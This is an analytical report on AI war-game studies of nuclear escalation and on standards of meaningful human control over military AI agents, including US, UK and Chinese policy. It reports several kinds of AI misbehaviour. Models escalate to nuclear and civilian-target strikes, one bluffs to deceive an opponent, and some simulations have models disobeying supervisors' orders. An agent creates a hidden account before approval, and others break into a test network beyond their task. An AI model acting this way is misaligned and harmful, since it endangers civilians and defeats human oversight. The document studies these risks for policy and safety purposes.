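The public evidence on what an AI model would recommend in a nuclear crisis comes from simulations, whose results vary widely. In one 2026 study, almost every game escalated to nuclear strikes, while in another study the models recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of their answers. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

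### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one AI model at a time play all eight nations of a simulated world. Each turn, the eight copies sent one another private messages and chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2 Chat and an early version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

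All five models escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear acts. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes in its summary of the results that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared teams of national security experts with models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, none of which was nuclear. On the others, the models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's choice. The published version reports 107 experts, and another version reports 214.

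A smaller comparison had the opposite result. In December 2023, George Mason University simulated a crisis over Taiwan with one security council run by people and another by AI. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people consistently tried to escalate, while the AI played defensively. One exercise is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that models are always more aggressive than people.

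Rivera and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of what current models would choose. Their method remains more useful, and later researchers have built on it.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

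Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side that got five points ahead won at once. A threat to destroy cities earned little until one side had used nuclear weapons.

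Payne also added accidents to the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

| Highest level reached | Games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
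|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | 3 of 21 games | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model's column gives a share of its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed below the tactical level, running for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

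Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini launched it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports said that the enemy was about to strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. In one game of the scenario in which Gemini attacked, Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, reasoning that the intelligence might be wrong, and it eventually won.

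### What the 95% means

Press reports gave conflicting versions of these figures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of the games, which matches the paper. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the 95% figure to signalling in its headline, but at least one side signalled in every game. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75% and strategic threats at about half. Those numbers are close to the averages of the three models' rates (76% and 43%), so Live Science may have counted players instead of games.

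Even the paper's figure may be somewhat too high. Payne's category of "tactical use" includes every step from a limited strike upwards, and two of those steps are only threats against cities. An appendix lists three such threats that had less effect than they would have had after a nuclear strike. If no state used a nuclear weapon later in those games, the true count would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

The 95% figure also describes whole games, and most turns in them were far less violent. An online critique of the study, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model reached the tactical level or above in at most 11% of its actions. It also objects that Payne counted accidents among the models' actions. Excluding them would reduce the all-out attacks from three to one. It might also lower the 95%, but Payne does not report how many games reached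 the tactical level only by accident.

### Concessions, bluffs and accidents

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for models to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession gave up territory and gained nothing in return. Backing down would also lose the player its allies or its standing, according to the scenarios, so human players might have refused as well.

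Claude bluffed, and its opponents failed to learn from it. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 60 to 70% of its more severe actions went beyond what it had announced. The game's design encouraged this, since players submitted the announcement and the action separately, so the result is better evidence that a model can deceive an opponent than that it would do so unprompted.

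Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever admitted an accident to its rival, as a leader might after an agent went too far, although Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider it. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and one model concluded from an accident that its rival was unreliable.

Nuclear strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at the tactical level or above after which the opponent had another turn. The opponent de-escalated after four of them.

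### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical line in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

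In one of those wins, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It acknowledged that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but launched a limited one, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

If the games were independent, a difference as large as one in six versus eight in eight would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the deadline may not fully explain the difference, because Payne used different scenarios for the two conditions, and some of those with deadlines were more alarming. In one, the model read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it read that its government would be destroyed if it lost.

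Payne acknowledges that this design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed between the two conditions, while GPT-5.2's more than doubled. So the alarming scenarios did not make every model act more severely, and something about GPT-5.2 made it respond to the scenarios, the deadline or both. An armed force that tested such a model only in exercises without a time limit could badly misjudge how it would behave in a real operation with one.

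### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that war games exist to study human judgement, and that games between AI models produce data only about AI models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but it matters much less for predicting what an AI agent would do, which requires data about models.

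Panda and Reddie also offer training data as an explanation for the escalation. The classic works of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts deal with how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. The public text used to train a model would therefore contain much more of the exaggeration than of the doubts.

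Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rated its answers, and that a desperate situation can overcome that restraint. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and AI companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to check. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), subtitled "We Don't Know", describes another game with AI players, a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states.

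The right remedy depends on why the models escalate. Developers could add more writing about restraint to the training data, but this would do little if the models escalate mainly because a game rewards them for it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test with no opponent and no score. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend what a state should do. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences to the scenarios. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

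About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. Models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

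The other scenarios concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how to stop another state from building them. A model's answers on escalation were a poor predictor of its answers here. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Nearly every answer from every model advised against building nuclear weapons.

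The models were often inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was to be expected because the researchers used a setting that allows randomness and shuffled the options each time. But a planner who asked only once would see a single confident answer, with no sign that the next might differ.

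Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, so a more consistent model is not necessarily safer.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models sometimes reasoned from such policies, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

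Changing the wording of the prompt had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Fixed options can hide what a model would otherwise advise. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts and added "None of the above", the models picked it in 19% of the answers about escalation, then usually combined or qualified the listed options. They picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the refusals to cooperate in the main test may therefore have come from models that would have cooperated conditionally.

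### Strikes on civilian targets

The choice of targets can also make a crisis worse, even without nuclear weapons. In 2025, Drinkall adapted a simulation by Rivera and colleagues to test whether models respect the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that forces may attack military targets but not civilian ones. In each simulation, one model played all six invented nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

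All three models attacked purely civilian targets, which included a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama did so at least once in about 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in 17%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on these targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The difference between Llama and Gemini is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average could differ from either by chance.

The models largely avoided civilian targets. In each simulation, six nations took three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. Five of the 30 options were strikes on civilians, so choosing at random would have produced about 42 such strikes. The lower rate is only modestly reassuring, because deliberately attacking a refugee camp is unlawful even if it rarely happens.

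The strikes also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each type of target that was wholly or partly civilian an estimated number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, but they are the same in every turn, so the increase reflects a change in which targets the models chose. Drinkall cautions that half of the listed actions were military strikes, which may have encouraged aggression.

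### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 is the only model tested in both Payne's tournament and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 64% of its appearances in the tournament but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on the benchmark. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests.

| Test | The model's role | Decisions | Options |
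|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a state, against another model | About 16 turns per game | 30, of which 10 are nuclear |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a state | One answer per prompt | 5, of which 2 are nuclear |
| Drinkall | Six nations in the same conflict | 14 turns per simulation | 30, of which 5 are strikes on civilians |

Repeated choices explain much of why nuclear strikes occurred in so many games of Payne's tournament. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, at least one strike would occur in 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per choice. This calculation assumes the choices were independent, but one side's strike often provoked another. Still, a model that looks restrained in single answers can produce a nuclear war quite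 often if it has to choose repeatedly.

The rest of the gap probably comes from incentives and roles. In Payne's game, a model lost territory if it held back, and a player facing defeat on the last turn had nothing to gain from restraint. The benchmark did not reward any answer. Payne also gave the models leaders' personalities to play, which an adviser does not have. One leader was "unpredictable" and had staked his reputation on challenging the established order.

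The list of options seems to affect models' choices less than one might expect. Two of the benchmark's five options were nuclear, so choosing at random would have meant a nuclear choice 40% of the time, well above any model's rate. But a list can still leave out the best answer, as the conditional offers on arms control showed.

### From simulations to deployed agents

Each test resembles a different military use. The benchmark is closest to decision support, and it suggests that such a system would seldom propose a nuclear strike but might propose nuclear threats fairly often. It cannot show what a commander would then do, or what the model would advise if it could first request more information.

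Payne's tournament is closer to a long-running agent facing an opponent that reacts. It shows that a model's restraint can depend on the situation. But it gives no rate that applies to a real crisis, where no rule awards territory for the more severe move and a commander can halt the agent. Drinkall's simulation resembles the drafting of target lists, although real planners also have lawyers and lists of protected sites.

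None of the three tested an agent as an armed force would deploy it, with its own instructions, tools and classified documents. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the model inside it. OpenAI's results after the attack on Hugging Face support this warning. When it repeated its test with different instructions and software, attacks outside the task became much rarer. Instructions that emphasised winning quickly could have the opposite effect.

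Instructions may not be enough to control a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger. An agent without access to the launch system could not carry out such a strike, whatever it chose.

None of the three tests included the newer Astra models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, and newer models could be more or less cautious than GPT-5.2. The tests also had no human comparison group, so they cannot show whether officers given the same scenarios, rules and deadlines would have done better.

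An armed force could fill some of these gaps by putting its own agent and staff through the same crises, with and without a deadline. It would need many runs to find rare but serious choices. If an agent recommended a nuclear strike 2% of the time, testers would need to run the scenario about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

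## What meaningful human control requires

Tests can estimate how often an agent would recommend a nuclear strike, but people still have to decide how much of that decision a person should keep. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control," a phrase campaigners coined for armed robots. Others now apply it to software that advises commanders or breaks into networks, where it is less clear what a person would have to control.

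### From armed robots to AI agents

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on the law of weapons. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 thought the promise was too ambiguous, so it asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

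Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. An operator needs information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the result. Article 36 considered it clearly insufficient for a person only to set a mission's limits in advance.

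In 2013 the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Diplomats soon took up the phrase in UN talks on conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has since widened its concern beyond weapons to include AI in military decision-making and in information technology, according to its *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*.

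Some parts of the original wording fit these newer uses better than others. An agent that drafts a target list doesn't start an attack, so the requirement that a human take a positive action to start one hardly affects it, but the requirement that the operator know why the system suggested a target applies almost word for word.

### What the control is for

Davidovic lists four purposes behind calls for human judgement or control: safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions. They require different arrangements.

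If the purpose of human control is safety, a person should be involved only where that reduces errors, and there may be no such point. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, may protect a ship best if nobody has to approve each shot. Only evidence can show where human review helps, and a reviewer who catches 5% of errors adds little safety.

Responsibility requires a person who had enough knowledge and power to be held fairly responsible for the result. That person may have acted months before the operation. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that a state is responsible for what its own armed forces do, whether a human or a machine performed the act. The difficulty is therefore mainly in holding individuals responsible.

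Protecting dignity is the most demanding purpose of human control. If it is wrong for a machine to decide that someone dies, a person must make that decision, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) warned that fully autonomous weapons would take over life-and-death decisions that people had previously made.

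Institutions are more stable when citizens, soldiers and other states trust that people are in charge. Visible human control can support that trust even if it prevents few errors, but an accident may destroy the trust if it shows that the control was a formality.

The purposes can also conflict. An officer who approves every strike after 20 seconds may satisfy the demand that a human decide, but adds little safety and could easily end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that others designed.

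### Knowledge, time and the power to stop

Article 36 (2016) later developed its requirements from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. From these premises the group derived four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users.
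- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings.
- A person judges and acts in time, and can intervene later if necessary.
- The commander is accountable, and so are the people who produce and maintain the system.

These elements are matters of degree. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, people have less control over a system that operates across a larger area or for longer. Civilians may arrive after the launch, or the commander's intent may change. The group also worried that armed forces would define "attack" too broadly. The laws of war require people to judge each attack, so a force that counted a month of machine strikes as one attack could make a single judgement at the start.

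The ICRC's conditions are easier to check. ICRC (2026) proposes limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, on the area, scale and duration of its operation, and on the situations in which forces may use it. People would have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene in time and deactivate it. The ICRC also proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, regardless of how closely they are supervised.

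Nayak and colleagues turn similar conditions into a score for cyber operations. They rate each operation from 0 to 1 on five points and combine the ratings:

*control score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit*

"Time" measures how long people can still reverse an action after seeing it. "Audit" measures whether anyone outside the unit can review a log of what the system did. The eleven state operations in the study score from 0.19 to 0.66, with Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, at 0.44. Override has the lowest rating in eight of the operations, but prediction is rated lower in the other three, including NotPetya. The ratings therefore only partly support Nayak and colleagues' claim that override is the limiting factor in all eleven.

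They also calculate a minimum score. If *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, then:

*minimum score = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)*

With *R* set at 15, the minimum passing score is 0.875 when *p* is 85% and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. A perfectly controlled attack on a hospital would score 1 and therefore pass, even though it would normally be unlawful. Nayak and colleagues accept that a passing score does not prove compliance, and call their weights and ratings illustrative. The formula can usefully show which condition an operation fails, but the exact numbers mean little.

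### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define meaningful human control in a way that does not require anyone to be near the machine when it acts. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

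The first requirement is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, and would still have to do so if those reasons or facts were different. For example, it would have to report whether there were children at the target. If the commander then had a reason to call off the strike, the system would have to change its behaviour accordingly.

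A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The reasons can be those of the operator, designers, lawmakers or other people. Two experts who accept the definition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons matter.

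Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Their responsibility can rest on an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who was responsible when they decided to drink.

Tracing fails if no single person has both of these kinds of understanding. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

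Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that someone must decide shortly before each attack. They also separate control from good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and is guilty because of that control.

### Judgment instead of control

The United States prefers a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Britain has used a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports.

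A person can finish exercising judgment before an operation begins, but control normally lasts while it runs. A commander could think carefully about a target and then launch an agent that never reports back, as the Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE. The commander would have exercised judgment but could no longer stop the agent.

The word "appropriate" is useful because missile defence and a bombing raid need different amounts of human involvement. Its weakness is that the armed force using the system usually decides what is appropriate. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it expresses a general principle that doesn't vary with the context.

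### Three test cases

Suppose agents are copying files from a foreign ministry. An officer chose the ministry, approved the first break-in and will approve the final selection of files, much as GTG-1002's operators did. In a second case, an agent defending a power company is allowed to isolate computers and block connections without asking, but only inside the company's own network. In a third, an agent ranks buildings as targets for a commander, who approves or rejects each strike.

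| Account | Spying campaign | Defensive agent | Target-ranking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 and ICRC conditions | Fails between approvals, unless the officer has limited where the agents may go and can halt them | Passes if its limits are firm and staff can switch it off | Fails unless the commander learns why each building is on the list and has time to check |
| Tracking | Passes if the agents would leave a system alone when the officer has reason to spare it | Passes if it would keep a computer running that a hospital's power depends on | Passes if a building would drop off the list after becoming a school |
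| Tracing | Passes if someone on the team knows how the agents fail and accepts responsibility | Passes if the same is true of someone at the company | Fails if only the designers know its limits and only the commander feels responsible |
| Appropriate judgment | Probably passes | Passes, because people exercised judgment when they set the limits | Passes on paper, because the commander decides |

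The spying campaign shows why the number of approvals matters less than what agents do between them. GTG-1002's operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so the agents could not respond to the operators' real reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so the system could still respond to those reasons at each approval, when the operators could redirect the agents. But the agents created their hidden account before anyone approved the selection of data, and by then it would have been too late for the operators to act on a reason not to create it.

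The accounts differ least on the defensive agent. ICRC (2016) found that people seem to keep control of existing missile-defence weapons by limiting their task, targets, location and operating time, and by being able to deactivate them. The power company could control its agent the same way. Nayak and colleagues are less sure, because many defensive systems lack a real-time override by design. They scored a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system with a stop switch at 0.91, but three copies of a language model rated the same system only 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 minimum.

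I think override gets too much weight in this case, because people need less power to prevent an action when they can easily reverse it. People can't stop the agent from isolating the first computer, but they can reconnect it a few minutes later and halt the agent before it isolates a hundred more.

The accounts of meaningful human control disagree most about the target-ranking agent. If a commander's decision is enough for control, the arrangement needs no change. Article 36's conditions would require the commander to see the evidence behind each entry in the ranking. Testers could check tracking by altering one fact in the data, such as adding a wall between a school and a base, and seeing whether the ranking changes. Tracing would require training the commander in how the agent fails, even if the evidence on the screen and the ranking improved.

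### What changes in cyber operations

Cyber operations seldom kill anyone directly, so dignity matters less in judging them. Article 36's original formula may not apply either, because it tied control to individual "attacks", and lawyers still disagree about what counts as an attack in cyberspace. According to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manuals, the leading guides to international law on cyber operations, were divided on the question. They disagreed, for instance, about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it is enough. Copying a ministry's files would probably not count as an attack.

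A standard for agents therefore needs a different unit of control. It could require human control over each entry into a new organisation's systems and each irreversible action. This would cover spying without requiring people to approve every command.

The effects of a cyber operation can also spread beyond a geographic limit. NotPetya did damage in 65 countries, according to Nayak and colleagues. A hospital may be one network connection away from a ministry in another country, so a list of permitted systems is a better limit than a border. The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and civilian objects would be hard to apply literally, because soldiers and civilians share so much of the internet. Doing so would rule out most offensive operations by agents that act without approval.

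Secrecy mainly affects accountability. An intelligence agency could satisfy the tracing condition internally if an officer understands the agents and accepts responsibility for them. But the victims may never learn whom to blame, and the public may never learn that there was an operation. A body outside the unit, such as a court or a legislative committee with access to the logs, would have to hold the officer to account. Nayak and colleagues give full marks for audit only when an outside body can review the logs.

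### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to bind anyone. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes it as still relatively vague and contested in law. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (Robbins, 2023) notes that it leaves open which humans should have control and what they should control, such as the training data, the inputs or the outputs. Article 36 has called the phrase a "placeholder", and replied in 2016 that "appropriate" or "effective" would need defining just as much. That is true, but it is less persuasive ten years later.

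The conditions for meaningful human control can be precise even if the phrase is not. For example, an inspector could check compliance with a rule that an agent may run for up to six hours, on 40 listed systems, with a stop command that works within ten seconds. The ICRC thinks human control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty even if the treaty never lists it as a requirement. A treaty could therefore state human control as its aim and make specific limits like these legally binding.

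Defenders of autonomy also argue that commanders have never had much control. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and some missiles and torpedoes already have a degree of autonomy. This is a good argument against requiring a stop button on every weapon, but a shell lands within minutes, roughly where the gunner aimed it. Article 36 observes that people justify existing automatic weapons on the grounds that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and how long it works. The operator of an agent that runs for days and revises its plan has much less understanding and control. Self-spreading worms are probably the most similar past weapons, and they are a poor precedent for accepting less control.

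The case for control at the design stage is stronger. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a British minister defending automatic defensive systems that year on the grounds that a person is always involved in setting their parameters. That may be nearly enough for the power company's agent, because its task is narrow and its limits stay fixed, but it is not enough for the target-ranking agent, whose designers can't know which buildings will matter next month. HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, the report of a global commission, calls for ethics and legal compliance to be built in throughout a system's life. It also calls for a ban on AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously, so it does not treat good design as sufficient either.

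Machines might also follow the law better than people who are frightened or exhausted, such as the crew of the USS Vincennes. If the purpose of human control is safety, evidence that machines are safer could justify reducing that control. No such evidence exists yet for agents that choose targets, and the strikes on civilians in Drinkall's simulations give some reason for doubt.

The advocacy group Article 36 argues that the laws of war place duties on people, and that a machine only carries out a process whose legality a person has judged. This argument does not depend on how good machines become. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral decision, with no correct answer for software to calculate. That is a good reason to keep a person responsible for the decision, but it does little to justify rejecting a system that demonstrably kills fewer civilians. A force could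 avoid choosing between human responsibility and fewer civilian deaths by having the machine warn against strikes that a person still has to approve.

Human control does not always slow an operation much. In Anthropic's example of an intrusion, human approval added only about 1% to 17% to the agents' working time, though the delay would be longer if the approving officer were asleep or had many requests waiting. A defensive agent with limits set in advance loses no time. These delays matter because the hardest objection to control is that a state that insists on it will lose to one that doesn't. The competition is real, and *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes an American cyber strategy that promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption. Even so, commanders have selfish reasons to want control, since an agent that strays can expose an operation or damage their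 own side's networks.

The less careful side would still win in some situations, especially where seconds matter and people can't set adequate limits beforehand. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, accepts that Western reforms based on meaningful human control are strategically defensible only alongside other measures, and calls for commitments that states can verify internationally. Verification would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agent's limits are partly software settings, which its owner could change as soon as the inspectors left.

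## Laws, directives and agreements on human control

No treaty sets specific limits on AI agents in cyber or military operations. The general laws of war apply to how states use agents, and several governments have written policies on autonomous weapons. The best-known, an American directive, excludes cyber operations.

### The American directive and its exclusions

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds the armed forces and the rest of the department, but not outside agencies such as the CIA.

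US Defense Department policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that this phrase did not appear in the policy before the 2023 revision. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

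The first exclusion in the directive is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that chose which computers to disable, including one that ran a water utility, would therefore need neither of the two rounds of approval required for an Army drone that chose which trucks to attack. Cyber operations have their own approval process, but much of it is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asks the same questions about an agent as about a drone.

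The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover an analysis agent that runs on a headquarters server and sends target lists to the staff. If the same software were part of a weapon, it would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and for providing explanations to operators. It would still not need the senior review as long as a person selected the targets, because the directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous.

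CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating an AI-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the analysis agent under the testing rules. But having one officer approve each strike would still keep the whole chain out of the senior review, unless the Pentagon also changed its definition of "semi-autonomous".

### The 2026 order to revise it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so, or whether an updated version keeps the cyber exclusion.

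The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires all AI adopted by the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be controllable, not only AI used in weapons. It defines an AI system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An agency could meet this standard by noticing a mistake afterwards and fixing the software, which is adequate for a misfiled report but not for a strike.

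The order also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable or change an AI system that the forces depend on. This ban probably reflects the dispute with Anthropic. It makes sense for a commander in the middle of an operation, but it means nobody outside the government could stop an agent that had gone wrong.

In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would protect American troops from friendly fire, including fire that followed a bad recommendation from targeting software. He also warned that an adversary might trigger such accidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the existing reviews are hard to judge from outside because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them.

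### British and Chinese policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive in November 2024 that covers AI throughout the ministry's work, not only in weapons. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. In principle, the directive covers both analysis agents and cyber agents run by the armed forces. But Britain's offensive cyber unit, the National Cyber Force, is a joint venture with the intelligence agencies, and the directive does not bind those agencies.

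China has proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without any human control, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover only weapons that few armed forces would want. Agents that hack networks or rank targets would not be covered, because they are not lethal weapons.

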